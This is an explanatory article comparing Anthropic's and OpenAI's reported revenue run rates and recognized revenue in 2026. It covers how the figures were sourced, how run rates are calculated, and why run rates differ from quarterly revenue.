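# Anthropic's $65 billion run rate and OpenAI's revenue in 2026

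## The two companies and the figures reported in August 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are San Francisco companies that develop large AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. For years OpenAI was the much larger business. In August 2026 the press reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year at the end of July, and OpenAI's at about $40 billion a year in mid-August. Axios compared the two figures in *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* and concluded that Anthropic had pulled ahead.

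Anthropic's revenue was very probably running ahead of OpenAI's, though by less than the $25 billion gap between the two figures. The companies appear to count sales through cloud partners differently, which makes Anthropic's lead look larger. Both figures are also annual projections based on a short period of rapid growth, not revenue that either company had already earned over a year.

### What the companies sell, and to whom

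Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and software developers. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* put the share of its revenue from enterprise customers at about 80%, and the investment firm InterCapital put the share from business customers at about 85%. These similar estimates both predate the company's public accounts. Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and edits software, is behind much of the company's growth. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Harrison Rolfes of the data firm PitchBook called it the biggest catalyst and said it was already bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year in February.

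Many of these customers pay for how much they use the model, while subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee. A developer connects a program to Claude, the program sends it requests, and the bill grows with the traffic. This usage-based revenue can jump from one month to the next when a large customer puts a new tool into service, and it can drop just as fast. According to Anthropic's October filing for a share sale, 11,900 enterprises were each worth more than $100,000 a year to the company, up from 950 at the end of September 2025, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

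OpenAI's main product has long been ChatGPT, and its main source of income has been consumers' monthly subscriptions to the better versions. OpenAI (2026) reported more than one billion weekly users in August, along with more than two million businesses. The company has added advertising, the coding agent Codex and a workplace agent, ChatGPT Work, to its subscription business.

By the summer, however, the contrast between a consumer company and a business supplier was fading. Enterprise sales made up more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue in June, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears*. In July they grew by 32%, while the company's total revenue grew by a little over 20%, as Asia Business Daily reported in *OpenAI Projects $40 Billion in Annualized Revenue as IPO Nears*. That difference raises the enterprise share by four or five percentage points in a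 month. Axios expected enterprise customers to account for more than half of revenue by the end of the year, but a week later Forlini (2026), in *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI's new chief revenue officer?*, cited CNBC as reporting that they already did, ahead of plan.

Both companies also sell their models through cloud partners, the large firms that rent out computing power. Amazon's cloud division sells Claude to its enterprise customers through its Bedrock service (Fortune, 2026), and Sacra, a research firm, lists Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as further outlets. OpenAI's GPT models are available through the same three cloud companies, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. A bank that already runs its software on Amazon's servers can conveniently pay for Claude through its Amazon bill. Amazon keeps part of the payment and passes the rest to Anthropic.

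### Revenue, run rate and the S-1

Revenue is what a company earns from its customers in a given period, before subtracting costs. Recognized revenue is revenue the company has already earned by delivering what it sold and has recorded in its accounts. American companies record it under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), which determine when a sale counts as revenue and how much of it counts.

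A run rate projects a company's annual revenue by scaling up its revenue from a short recent period, often one month, to a full year. News reports often call it "annualized revenue". It is not a GAAP measure, and companies define it differently, as the share-trading site Augment points out in *Anthropic's S-1*.

OpenAI's figures for 2025 show how much annual revenue and run rate can differ. The company's revenue for the year was $13.07 billion, according to leaked audited statements that RTTNews covered in *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount*. By the end of the year, it was bringing in nearly $2 billion a month, a run rate of nearly $24 billion a year.

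When the $65 billion and $40 billion figures appeared in August 2026, neither company had a public S-1 that readers could check them against. An S-1 is the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before its initial public offering (IPO), when it first sells shares to the public. It contains the prospectus for investors, including the company's accounts. A company may file a first draft confidentially, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Anthropic's public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), came out on October 26. OpenAI had also filed confidentially by August, and Forlini thought its IPO would probably come in 2027.

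Some of the coverage conflated run rate with revenue. Edwards (2026), in the Fortune newsletter *Anthropic's annual revenue run rate reportedly hits $65 billion*, put the news under the line "Anthropic books $65 billion in revenues". Booking revenue means recording it, and Anthropic had recorded $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Tully's account of the S-1.

A second error is in International Business Times' *Anthropic Revenue Run Rate Hits $65 Billion* (2026), which gave Anthropic roughly $10 billion of "actual revenue" for 2025. The other figures rule this out. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion, according to Tully, and its run rate at the end of December was about $9 billion, or $750 million a month. Even if it had earned $750 million every month from July, the second half would have added only $4.5 billion, leaving the full year below $6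 billion. The $10 billion appears to be a run rate mislabeled as revenue.

### Where the August figures came from

Bloomberg broke the OpenAI story on August 13 and the Anthropic story on August 17. Neither company had announced its number.

Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's run rate had passed $40 billion, roughly double its level at the end of 2025. PYMNTS, summarizing that report, attributed the figure to people familiar with the company's performance who spoke on condition of anonymity. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's cofounder and president, told employees in an internal message about a new hire that the run rate had risen by more than 20% from June to July. Asia Business Daily, also working from Bloomberg's report, likewise attributed the run rate to unnamed sources and the growth figure to Brockman's message.

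A few days later, Axios attributed the $40 billion itself to Brockman's message. A total that the company's president had put in writing would be stronger evidence than one from unnamed people. Axios may have learned more about the message than Bloomberg printed, but two outlets that followed Bloomberg's report closely contradict Axios's account. The safer reading is that Brockman vouched for the growth and unnamed people provided the total.

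None of these accounts gives an exact date for the $40 billion. Brockman's growth figure was for July, so the total is probably for July too, the same month as Anthropic's figure. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. On the same day, it announced that it had appointed Dali Rajic as chief revenue officer, in a statement that gave counts of users and businesses but no revenue figure.

Anthropic's figures came out in two steps, the first on August 15. The Bloomberg article *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) cited documents that the company was showing to prospective investors. According to the documents, preliminary revenue for April to June was more than $11.5 billion, compared with $787 million in the same quarter of 2025. Lipschultz and Metz cautioned that the figures could still change, and Anthropic declined to comment.

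On Monday, August 17, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had a run rate of more than $65 billion. Reuters reported the same figure that day, citing one person familiar with the matter. According to the Reuters story carried by the Cyprus Mail, that person said Anthropic had shared the figure with investors as part of ongoing financial updates. CNBC cited three sources, who asked for anonymity because the information was confidential. They said the update came the weekend before, according to International Business Times' account of the CNBC report.

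Three news organizations reported the same number, which leaves little doubt that Anthropic told its investors $65 billion. Their reports don't independently confirm that the figure was right, because they all rely on Anthropic's own count. The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* stressed that the company had not published the figure, and advised treating it as "directional rather than definitive". Anthropic was about to sell shares, so it had good reason to emphasize its best month. OpenAI had much the same reason, since it had its own IPO in view.

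There are still reasons to take Anthropic's number seriously. The company itself had published its two previous milestones, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May, as the software developer Willison (2026) recorded at the time, and $65 billion two months later continues that growth. The other figure leaked that week, a preliminary "more than $11.5 billion" for the second quarter, matched the $11.6 billion Tully found in the S-1. This suggests that Anthropic was giving investors sound figures, although it does not verify the July figure, which falls outside the quarter. In August, nobody could check OpenAI's $40 billion in the same way because its filing was still confidential.

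Bloomberg noted in its August 13 report that the two companies might not measure their run rates the same way. Lipschultz and Metz repeated the warning two days later, and Axios and The Next Web each included a similar one with the $65 billion figure. None of them explained what the difference might be. City AM had described one possible difference in June. It understood that Anthropic counted some sales through cloud platforms in full, while OpenAI counted only its own share of certain sales through them.

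Whether the $65 billion and $40 billion figures are comparable depends on the period each company measured, the rules it followed, and how much it counted of what customers pay Amazon, Microsoft or Google to use Claude or GPT. The Next Web calculated that Anthropic's second-quarter revenue equals about $46 billion a year, so the $65 billion figure depends on July revenue being far higher than the average of the previous three months. Recognized revenue has to follow GAAP, while a company can choose its own formula for a run rate.

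## How a run rate is calculated

Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews reported in May 2026 how Anthropic calculates its run rate (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to her report, the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and a month's subscription revenue by 12, then adds the two results.

Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who pay by usage. If July had the same mix, a $65 billion run rate would mean about $4 billion in usage revenue over four weeks and $1.1 billion in subscription revenue for the month.

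It makes sense to treat the two separately. Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, almost a year, but subscribers pay only twelve times a year, so multiplying a full month of subscriptions by 13 would add a payment that nobody makes. Four weeks are also a steadier sample of office work than a calendar month, because every 28-day period contains exactly 20 weekdays, while July 2026 had 23 and August had 21. If businesses use Claude mainly on working days, which seems likely, a run rate based on calendar months could have dropped by as much as 9% in August with no change in demand.

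OpenAI's method is almost the same. It multiplies its total revenue for a recent four-week period by 13, The Information reported around March 2026, citing a person with direct knowledge of the company's finances. This is more exact than the usual description of a run rate as one month's revenue times 12, which Peers offered only as a loose definition in *Anthropic's Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* noted that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, treats subscriptions separately.

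Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and both are months older than Anthropic's S-1. Either company could have changed its formula since then, but switching between the common formulas would barely change the result.

### What the choice of formula is worth

A hypothetical company earns a steady $10 million a day from usage and $100 million a month from subscriptions, or $4,850 million in a 365-day year. The table shows the run rate it would report under each method.

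| Method | Calculation ($ million) | Run rate ($ million) | Difference from actual year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's formula | 280 × 13 + 100 × 12 | 4,840 | −0.2% |
| OpenAI's formula | 372 × 13 | 4,837 | −0.3% |
| A 30-day month times 12 | 400 × 12 | 4,800 | −1.0% |
| A 31-day month times 12 | 410 × 12 | 4,920 | +1.4% |
| February times 12 | 380 × 12 | 4,560 | −6.0% |

The $372 million in the OpenAI row is 28 days of usage plus 28 days' worth of subscriptions. The two companies' formulas give results that differ by less than a tenth of a percent, or under $100 million on a run rate of $65 billion.

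A four-week formula and the popular "month times 12" give results that differ by a percent or two, except in February, which is too short to represent a twelfth of the year. For July, Anthropic's formula gives the slightly lower figure. Growth raises that figure a little, because the last 28 days of a month leave out its first days, when sales were lower. If sales grow 15% a month, the increase is less than 1%.

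Differences in how the two companies annualize revenue are far too small to explain the $25 billion gap between Anthropic's reported run rate and OpenAI's. Even mistakenly multiplying a full calendar month's revenue by 13 would inflate a true run rate of $60 billion only to $65 billion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) also concluded that the companies annualize in roughly similar ways, and that the biggest difference is which sales through cloud partners they include.

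### Why a run rate exceeds the past year's revenue

With steady sales, a run rate and a year's revenue are nearly the same number. With fast growth they separate quickly.

Suppose a company sells $100 million in January and its sales grow by 15% every month. By December it sells $465 million a month. Multiplying that by 12 gives a run rate of $5.6 billion, but adding up the twelve months gives revenue of $2.9 billion. Both numbers are correct. The run rate is higher because it counts December's sales twelve times, and sales in every earlier month were lower.

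If sales grow by the same fraction g each month, the ratio of the December run rate to the year's revenue depends only on g and equals 12g(1 + g)¹¹ / ((1 + g)¹² − 1). The run rate is 1.3 times the year's revenue at 5% monthly growth, 1.6 times at 10%, 1.9 times at 15%, and almost 2.3 times at 20%.

Using the run rate as a forecast means assuming that monthly sales will neither grow nor shrink. If the imaginary company's sales stay at their December level, its revenue the following year will equal the run rate, $5.6 billion. If sales keep growing by 15% a month, revenue will be $15.5 billion, and if they shrink by 5% a month, it will be about $4.1 billion.

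Anthropic's 2025 looks much like this example. Its revenue for the year was $4.585 billion, according to Sacra, and its run rate at the end of the year was about $9 billion, or about twice as much. Growth accounts for the gap. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter article from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's run rate at $1 billion at the start of 2025. Steady growth from $1 billion to $9 billion is about 20% a month, which would have produced about $4 billion in revenue over the year. Anthropic earned somewhat more, so the gap was a little smaller than it would have been with steady growth.

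OpenAI's figures for 2026 show a gap of similar size. The company expected revenue of about $35 billion for the year and a run rate of $70 billion or more by the end of it, according to an October 10 Bloomberg report relayed in Chinese by 董 in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*. Steady growth does not fully explain this difference. OpenAI began the year at a run rate of between $20 billion and $24 billion, and if its sales had climbed evenly from there to $70 billion, it would have earned more than $40 billion in 2026. The $35 billion forecast therefore implies that much of the growth would come at the very end of the year. Bloomberg put the run rate at about $50 billion in early October, so OpenAI needed a 40% rise in less than three months to reach $70 billion. The $70 billion was a forecast of a run rate, so it is one step further from recorded sales than the $40 billion reported in August.

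The gap between run rate and annual revenue is smaller at a slower-growing company, such as the office-rental company WeWork. When WeWork filed to go public, it gave a run rate of $2.4 billion for the end of 2018, but its revenue for that year was $1.8 billion, or 25% less. Wingfield used this shortfall as a warning in *Why Tech 'Run Rates' Should Raise Eyebrows*. At Anthropic in 2025, the shortfall was about 50%.

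The length of the period matters just as much as growth does. In May, when Anthropic was announcing a run rate of $47 billion, the columnist Kwok annualized the company's actual and expected sales for the first half of the year in *Anthropic's turbo-growth is only half the AI story* and got about $31 billion. The next table repeats this calculation with the later figures. The last row adds Anthropic's revenue for the second half of 2025 to its revenue for the first half of 2026.

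| Period | Anthropic's revenue in the period | Scaled to a full year |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks to the end of July 2026 | about $5 billion (implied) | $65 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $46 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $33 billion |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | $19.7 billion | $19.7 billion |

The four rows describe the same company within a few weeks of the same date, but the top figure is more than three times the bottom one. The top figure is misleading only if readers mistake it for the bottom one, as some headlines in August encouraged them to do.

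### When a short period is not typical

Scaling up revenue from a short period also scales up whatever was unusual about that period. In early December 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that ads in ChatGPT had reached a run rate of $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday, the online shopping day that fell on November 30. The figure had been $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

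A run rate of $2 billion is about $5.5 million a day, and $3 billion is about $8.2 million. If the new figure came from Cyber Monday alone, then $2.7 million of extra advertising on one day added $1 billion to the run rate. Retailers advertise unusually heavily on Cyber Monday, so multiplying that day's revenue by 365 makes little sense.

The four-week formula would have dampened the spike. To lift a four-week run rate from $2 billion to $3 billion, OpenAI would have needed about $77 million of additional ad sales within the 28 days. If all of that had come on Cyber Monday, ad sales that day would have been about 15 times those of an ordinary day. So either Friar was using a much shorter period than four weeks, or ad sales had risen throughout the shopping season. Neither would be much help in predicting January's sales. The sum is small next to OpenAI's total, but it shows why a run rate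 has to be reported with the period it is based on.

Four weeks are not always long enough either. In May, an AI consultant told Axios that a client had spent $500 million in a single month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. Willison pointed out that multiplying such a bill by 12 adds $6 billion to a run rate, which would have been about an eighth of the $47 billion that Anthropic announced that month. The story comes from one anonymous consultant, and the bill may have fallen outside the 28 days that Anthropic measured. If it fell within them, the formula counted the accidental spending as if it would recur 13 times a year.

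With thousands of large customers, most such accidents should have little effect on the total, but Anthropic's revenue is fairly concentrated. The finance professor Damodaran (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* that, according to the filing, the company's five largest customers accounted for 25% of revenue. If that share also held in July, the five largest customers accounted for about $16 billion of the $65 billion run rate.

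### Run rate and recurring revenue

News reports often call these figures annual recurring revenue (ARR). Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* described ARR as the companies' new battleground. The term comes from subscription software and implies that the revenue will recur, which a run rate does not.

Ratnatunga (2025), in *ARR Growth Metric*, defines ARR as monthly recurring revenue multiplied by 12. The important step is to first exclude revenue from anything customers are not expected to buy again. Less Wrong's *The Ambiguity of ARR*, a post on a personal blog, gives setup fees and consulting work as examples of what software firms used to leave out. The remaining revenue was fairly likely to recur, because business customers signed long contracts and seldom left.

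Software companies also shared conventions that made their figures reliable. They typically sold annual access per employee, and they distinguished between the value of contracts signed but not yet in use, ARR, and recognized revenue. Between 80% and 90% of the signed value usually turned into ARR, according to Fortune (2025), so investors could predict ARR from signed contracts.

Little of this applies to usage-based revenue. A developer who sends requests to Claude hasn't committed to a year of purchases. Kahn reported from the S-1 that much of Anthropic's revenue comes without a long-term commitment, and that its contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. The company has been trying to change this by offering lower prices to enterprises that sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend.

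The filing also shows that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations at the end of June. These are sales that customers have committed to but the company has not yet delivered. They equal about two months of revenue at July's pace. Some of them probably belong to later years, so the amount committed for the next twelve months is smaller.

The rest of the revenue can still last, because a company that has built Claude into its daily work may go on paying for years without a commitment to do so. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook described the revenue to Morningstar as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". That fits the evidence, since customers could have left throughout the first half of 2026 and instead spent far more. But "recurring" suggests a guarantee that mostly doesn't exist, and this spending has not yet been through a recession or a serious round of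 budget cuts.

In the earlier Morningstar article, Rolfes was harsher about how the two companies present their numbers, accusing both of an "ARR accounting arms race" and saying that neither reported on a basis that would survive an audit by one of the large accounting firms. "Arms race" is a reasonable description of two rivals preparing to sell shares. The point about audits is weaker, because auditors examine recognized revenue and there is no accounting standard for run rates. A company can extrapolate from a month or a quarter, or add up contracts for the coming year, and call the result its ARR.

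### Damodaran's objection and the case for run rates

Damodaran, who teaches at New York University, objects more to the attention run rates receive than to how they are calculated. Shortly before Anthropic's S-1 came out, he argued that investors would price the two companies rather than value them. Pricing a share means judging what other investors will pay for it, usually by comparing a few headline numbers, while valuing it means estimating the cash the business will eventually produce. He called run rates "buzzy metrics" that are used for pricing.

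Damodaran was blunter in remarks to Bloomberg that 董 relayed, comparing the study of run rates to that of a kindergartner's report card. In his view, arguments about how to calculate the figure distract from the larger question of how much both companies must eventually sell to cover their spending and justify valuations above $1 trillion. When the S-1 appeared, he did the exercise he recommends, using the company's growth, profitability, investment needs and risks.

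This is a strong argument against using a run rate to decide what a company is worth, but a weaker one against using it to measure how large the company is now. The obvious alternative, last year's revenue, is badly out of date at these growth rates. You and Bye used run rates for this reason, which let them show in August that the two companies' combined sales had grown 3.5-fold since the start of the year. Annual accounts could not have shown this before 2027.

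Despite the measure's reputation for overstating revenue, both companies' run rates at the end of 2025 were too low as forecasts of 2026 revenue. Anthropic's was about $9 billion, twice its revenue for 2025, and the company then brought in $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026. OpenAI's was no more than $24 billion, and the company later expected revenue of about $35 billion for 2026.

Anthropic's July run rate of $65 billion was also close to its later revenue. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Sacra, a pace of $68 billion a year, so the run rate was about 4% too low. A more cautious estimate in August, based on second-quarter revenue, would have been $46 billion a year, almost a third too low.

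These successes all come from a period of rising sales, and a run rate can be too low as a forecast only if sales keep rising. After a peak, the same method would just as easily overstate the coming year's revenue. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that it expects its growth rate to decline over time and to fluctuate, Kahn reported. Damodaran saw growth already slowing in the third quarter, as OpenAI gained market share, computing capacity ran short and some enterprises moved to cheaper open models. Slower growth brings a run rate closer to the past year's revenue, which leaves less reason to prefer it to the audited number.

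## The run rates reported through 2026

Anthropic's reported run rate passed OpenAI's in the second half of March 2026, nearly five months before the August headlines. OpenAI closed part of the gap in August and September, but its growth stopped in October while Anthropic's picked up again.

### Where the figures come from

Anthropic announced most of its figures itself, and Willison collected the statements. It reported a run rate of $14 billion on February 12, when it announced a funding round. On April 6, it reported more than $30 billion in the announcement of a computing deal with Google and the chipmaker Broadcom. In late May, it announced another funding round and said its run rate had crossed $47 billion earlier that month. The $65 billion figure for July leaked from an update to investors.

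The October figure has the strongest source. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 10, put the run rate at about $81 billion on October 31, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. Anthropic had left the number blank in the previous amendment. The filing uses the formula that Kwok had reported in May, so Anthropic probably calculated its earlier figures the same way.

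Anthropic warned that its $81 billion run rate rests on internal data that no outside party has verified and is not a forecast, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The figure can also include payments from customers whom Anthropic later finds to be breaking its usage rules. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, cites Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its rules or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At the same share, they would account for $4 billion to $6 billion of the $81 billion.

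OpenAI has published much less. At the end of March it put its revenue at about $2 billion a month, which The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Revenue Run Rate Surpasses $30 Billion as Enterprise Demand Accelerates* converted into a run rate of roughly $24 billion. Most of the other figures come from unnamed people. Muppidi's *OpenAI Tops $25 Billion in Annualized Revenue as Anthropic Narrows Gap* reported annualized revenue of more than $25 billion, probably as of the end of February. Reuters' summary of that story, *OpenAI tops US25 billion in annualized revenue The Information reports*, put the 2025 level at more than $20 billion.

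The forecasting site FutureSearch cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's run rate was "approaching $50 billion" at the end of September, counting only OpenAI's share of sales through partners. The November figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

No dated OpenAI total for April, May or June has surfaced, but later growth rates allow a rough estimate for the end of June. Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* reports that the run rate rose by more than 20% in July. If it was just above $40 billion after that rise, it was about $33 billion a month earlier. FutureSearch puts growth over the whole third quarter at roughly 70%, which implies only $29 billion at the end of June. These estimates conflict, because a rise of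 a little over 20% from $29 billion would bring the run rate to only about $35 billion in July. The $33 billion estimate is better because Brockman stated the July growth rate in writing.

| Date | Company | Run rate | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Anthropic | about $9 billion | Company announcement | Willison |
| End of 2025 | OpenAI | more than $20 billion | Press report | Reuters |
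| February 12, 2026 | Anthropic | $14 billion | Company announcement | Willison |
| About the end of February | OpenAI | more than $25 billion | Leak | Muppidi |
| End of March | OpenAI | about $24 billion | Company's monthly revenue times 12 | The Deep Dive |
| April 6 | Anthropic | more than $30 billion | Company announcement | Willison |
| May | Anthropic | more than $47 billion | Company announcement | Willison |
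| End of June | OpenAI | about $33 billion | Worked back from July growth | Benzinga |
| End of July | Anthropic | $65 billion | Leak | Axios |
| Probably July | OpenAI | more than $40 billion | Leak | Benzinga |
| September 30 | Anthropic | about $71 billion | Ehsan's calculation | Ehsan |
| End of September | OpenAI | just under $50 billion | Press report, own share of partner sales only | FutureSearch |
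| October 31 | Anthropic | about $81 billion | Securities filing | Ehsan |
| End of November | OpenAI | about $50 billion | Leak | Forlini |

### When Anthropic passed OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's run rate was still more than three times Anthropic's. OpenAI's was $13 billion in August, according to You and Bye, and Anthropic's was $4 billion in July, according to Fortune (2026). By mid-February 2026, OpenAI's was less than twice Anthropic's. Muppidi's report on OpenAI's $25 billion run rate still described Anthropic as narrowing the gap.

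On April 6 Anthropic announced a run rate of more than $30 billion. OpenAI had reported about $24 billion a week earlier, so it would have had to grow by a quarter within days to stay ahead. Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* and The Deep Dive both concluded at the time that Anthropic had passed OpenAI, although Neowin added that the companies calculate revenue slightly differently.

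The crossing therefore came between the end of February and April 6. If Anthropic grew at a steady rate between its February and April announcements, it passed $24 billion around March 21 and $25 billion around March 24. Its actual growth was surely less steady, but You and Bye's account also supports a date in March. They wrote that Anthropic more than tripled its run rate in the first quarter, which would put it above $27 billion by March 31.

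The evidence doesn't allow a more exact date, mainly because OpenAI's own run rate for March is missing. The $2 billion a month is rounded. Monthly revenue of $1.95 billion would mean a run rate of $23.4 billion, and $2.1 billion would mean $25.2 billion. Rounding probably also explains why OpenAI's run rate seems to fall from more than $25 billion in February to $24 billion in March.

If OpenAI had counted sales through cloud partners the way Anthropic does, its run rate would have been higher, and Anthropic might not have passed it until April or May. OpenAI's totals for those two months are unknown.

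Anthropic moved ahead mostly through its own growth. The Deep Dive reported that the number of businesses spending at least $1 million a year on Claude more than doubled between February and early April, to more than 1,000. You and Bye suggest that coding agents reached a critical threshold around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model in late 2025, and compare the effect with the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI grew by at most 25% in the first three months of the year. It missed several monthly sales targets as Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

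In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's a year later, as quoted in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026). Anthropic's run rate passed OpenAI's less than four months after he said this.

The gap narrowed from about $25 billion in July to about $21 billion at the end of September, because OpenAI's run rate grew by almost a quarter in those two months and Anthropic's by only 9%. Price cuts contributed to Anthropic's slowdown. The company estimated that they reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra. In October Anthropic's run rate grew by 14% while OpenAI's barely changed, and the gap widened to about $31 billion.

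### Doubts about the $30 billion

Dating the crossing to March depends on Anthropic's $30 billion figure, which not everyone believed. Willison noted in May that Ed Zitron, who often criticizes the finances of AI companies, was extremely skeptical of it. Willison had also seen other people dismiss the run rates because they came from Anthropic, and he disagreed with them. He argued that the company had put the numbers in its funding announcements, and that lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud. Anthropic also knew that its S-1 would soon reveal the real numbers.

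The fraud argument is weaker for the $30 billion figure than for the others because, according to Willison's list, Anthropic announced it with the Google and Broadcom deal rather than with a funding round. The argument also rules out only outright lies, since a company can choose a flattering four weeks or a generous definition without committing fraud.

Willison's point about the S-1 has held up better. Anthropic's quarterly accounts are now public, so the announced run rates can be checked against the revenue it recorded. A run rate is based on the four weeks before its date, so it best reflects revenue about two weeks earlier. If the figures are shifted to account for this, and if growth between them was steady, Anthropic should have earned about $4.7 billion from January to March. It reported $4.73 billion. If the run rate in early April had been $20 billion, revenue for the quarter would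 have been only about $3.9 billion.

The match is this close partly by luck, because Anthropic rounded its run rates. The second quarter fits less well. The announced figures imply revenue of between $11.6 billion and $12.8 billion, depending on when in May the run rate crossed $47 billion, and the actual result was just under $11.6 billion. The $47 billion figure may have been based on an unusually good four weeks. Still, nothing in the accounts suggests that Anthropic invented its growth. This check can't show whether Anthropic should count sales through cloud partners in full, because the company presumably counts them the same way in its run rate and its accounts.

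### Estimates from outside

Research firms estimate run rates between company announcements, with mixed success. TickerTrends, which sells data to investors, put Anthropic's run rate at $74.1 billion on July 23. By Anthropic's own count, it was about $65 billion on July 31. The estimate was 14% too high, and the $9 billion error was as large as Anthropic's entire run rate at the end of 2025. Going by the September and October figures, Anthropic reached $74 billion around October 10.

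Sacra's estimate for the end of October was much closer, at $80 billion against $81 billion in the filing. The task was also easier than in July, when outside firms had no public accounts to check their methods against. By early November, Anthropic had published accounts through September.

Fortune reported on June 1 that Anthropic had told investors to expect a run rate above $50 billion by the end of the following month. The July figure, $65 billion, was 30% higher. Anthropic gave $50 billion as a minimum rather than a forecast, and a company preparing to sell shares has good reason to set a target it can beat.

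These misses matter when a comparison relies on a single estimate. An error of 14% could have changed which company was ahead in late March, when the two were only a few billion dollars apart, but would not have in July, when Anthropic's reported lead was more than 60%.

### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was about 20% below its internal expectations, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Forlini summarized. OpenAI had therefore expected about $62 billion. That is consistent with its October forecast of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, because steady growth from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December would have put the run rate at about $62.6 billion at the end of November. To reach $70 billion by the end of the year, OpenAI's run rate would have to grow by 40% in December.

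"Flat" is approximate, because the September and November figures are both rounded. A rise from $48 billion to $51 billion would also fit them, but growth would still have slowed to about 3% a month, from more than 20% in July.

The Journal's sources put at least part of the blame on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. Landymore (2026), covering the same report in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, wrote that customers had not increased their spending. Forlini also pointed to new competition from Google's Neon model and Amazon's Ergo. But Neon came out in late November and Ergo in December, so neither can explain much of a plateau that began around the start of October.

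Falling prices may have contributed. Benzinga, citing the Financial Times, reported in August that prices for leading US models had dropped by almost a quarter since mid-July. After a cut of that size, usage must rise by about a third to keep usage revenue level. OpenAI's run rate still rose through the summer, but if prices kept falling in the autumn, revenue could have stalled even as usage grew.

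OpenAI did not dispute the figures in the statements that Forlini and Landymore quoted. It said that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter, and it pointed to its cybersecurity products. These statements are compatible with a plateau, because the third quarter ended in September, just before growth stopped, and the $3 billion advertising run rate that Friar reported after Cyber Monday is only 6% of OpenAI's total.

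OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its run rate. According to Landymore, it takes its subscription revenue for a recent period and adds a projection of a year's usage, based on recent data. That method is closer to Anthropic's formula than to the one The Information reported around March. If "projection" only means multiplying recent usage, the two companies' methods barely differ. If OpenAI also builds in expected growth, its $50 billion is calculated more generously than Anthropic's $81 billion, and its current sales are running below $50 billion a year.

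## Revenue recognized quarter by quarter

Anthropic's quarterly revenue first exceeded OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, at $11.6 billion against a reported $6.7 billion. Over the first nine months of the year, Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion and OpenAI's was about $22.4 billion. These totals cover completed quarters, so unlike a run rate, they don't assume that one month's revenue will continue for a year.

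### Why a finished quarter is firmer evidence

A quarter's revenue is the sum of about 13 weeks of actual sales, so unusual sales are counted only once. An accidental bill of $500 million adds $500 million to the quarter's revenue but could add more than $6 billion to a run rate.

Accounting rules also leave a company less choice. If a customer pays $1,200 in advance for a year of Claude, Anthropic records $100 of revenue each month. The company also cannot pick a flattering period, because a quarter begins and ends on fixed dates.

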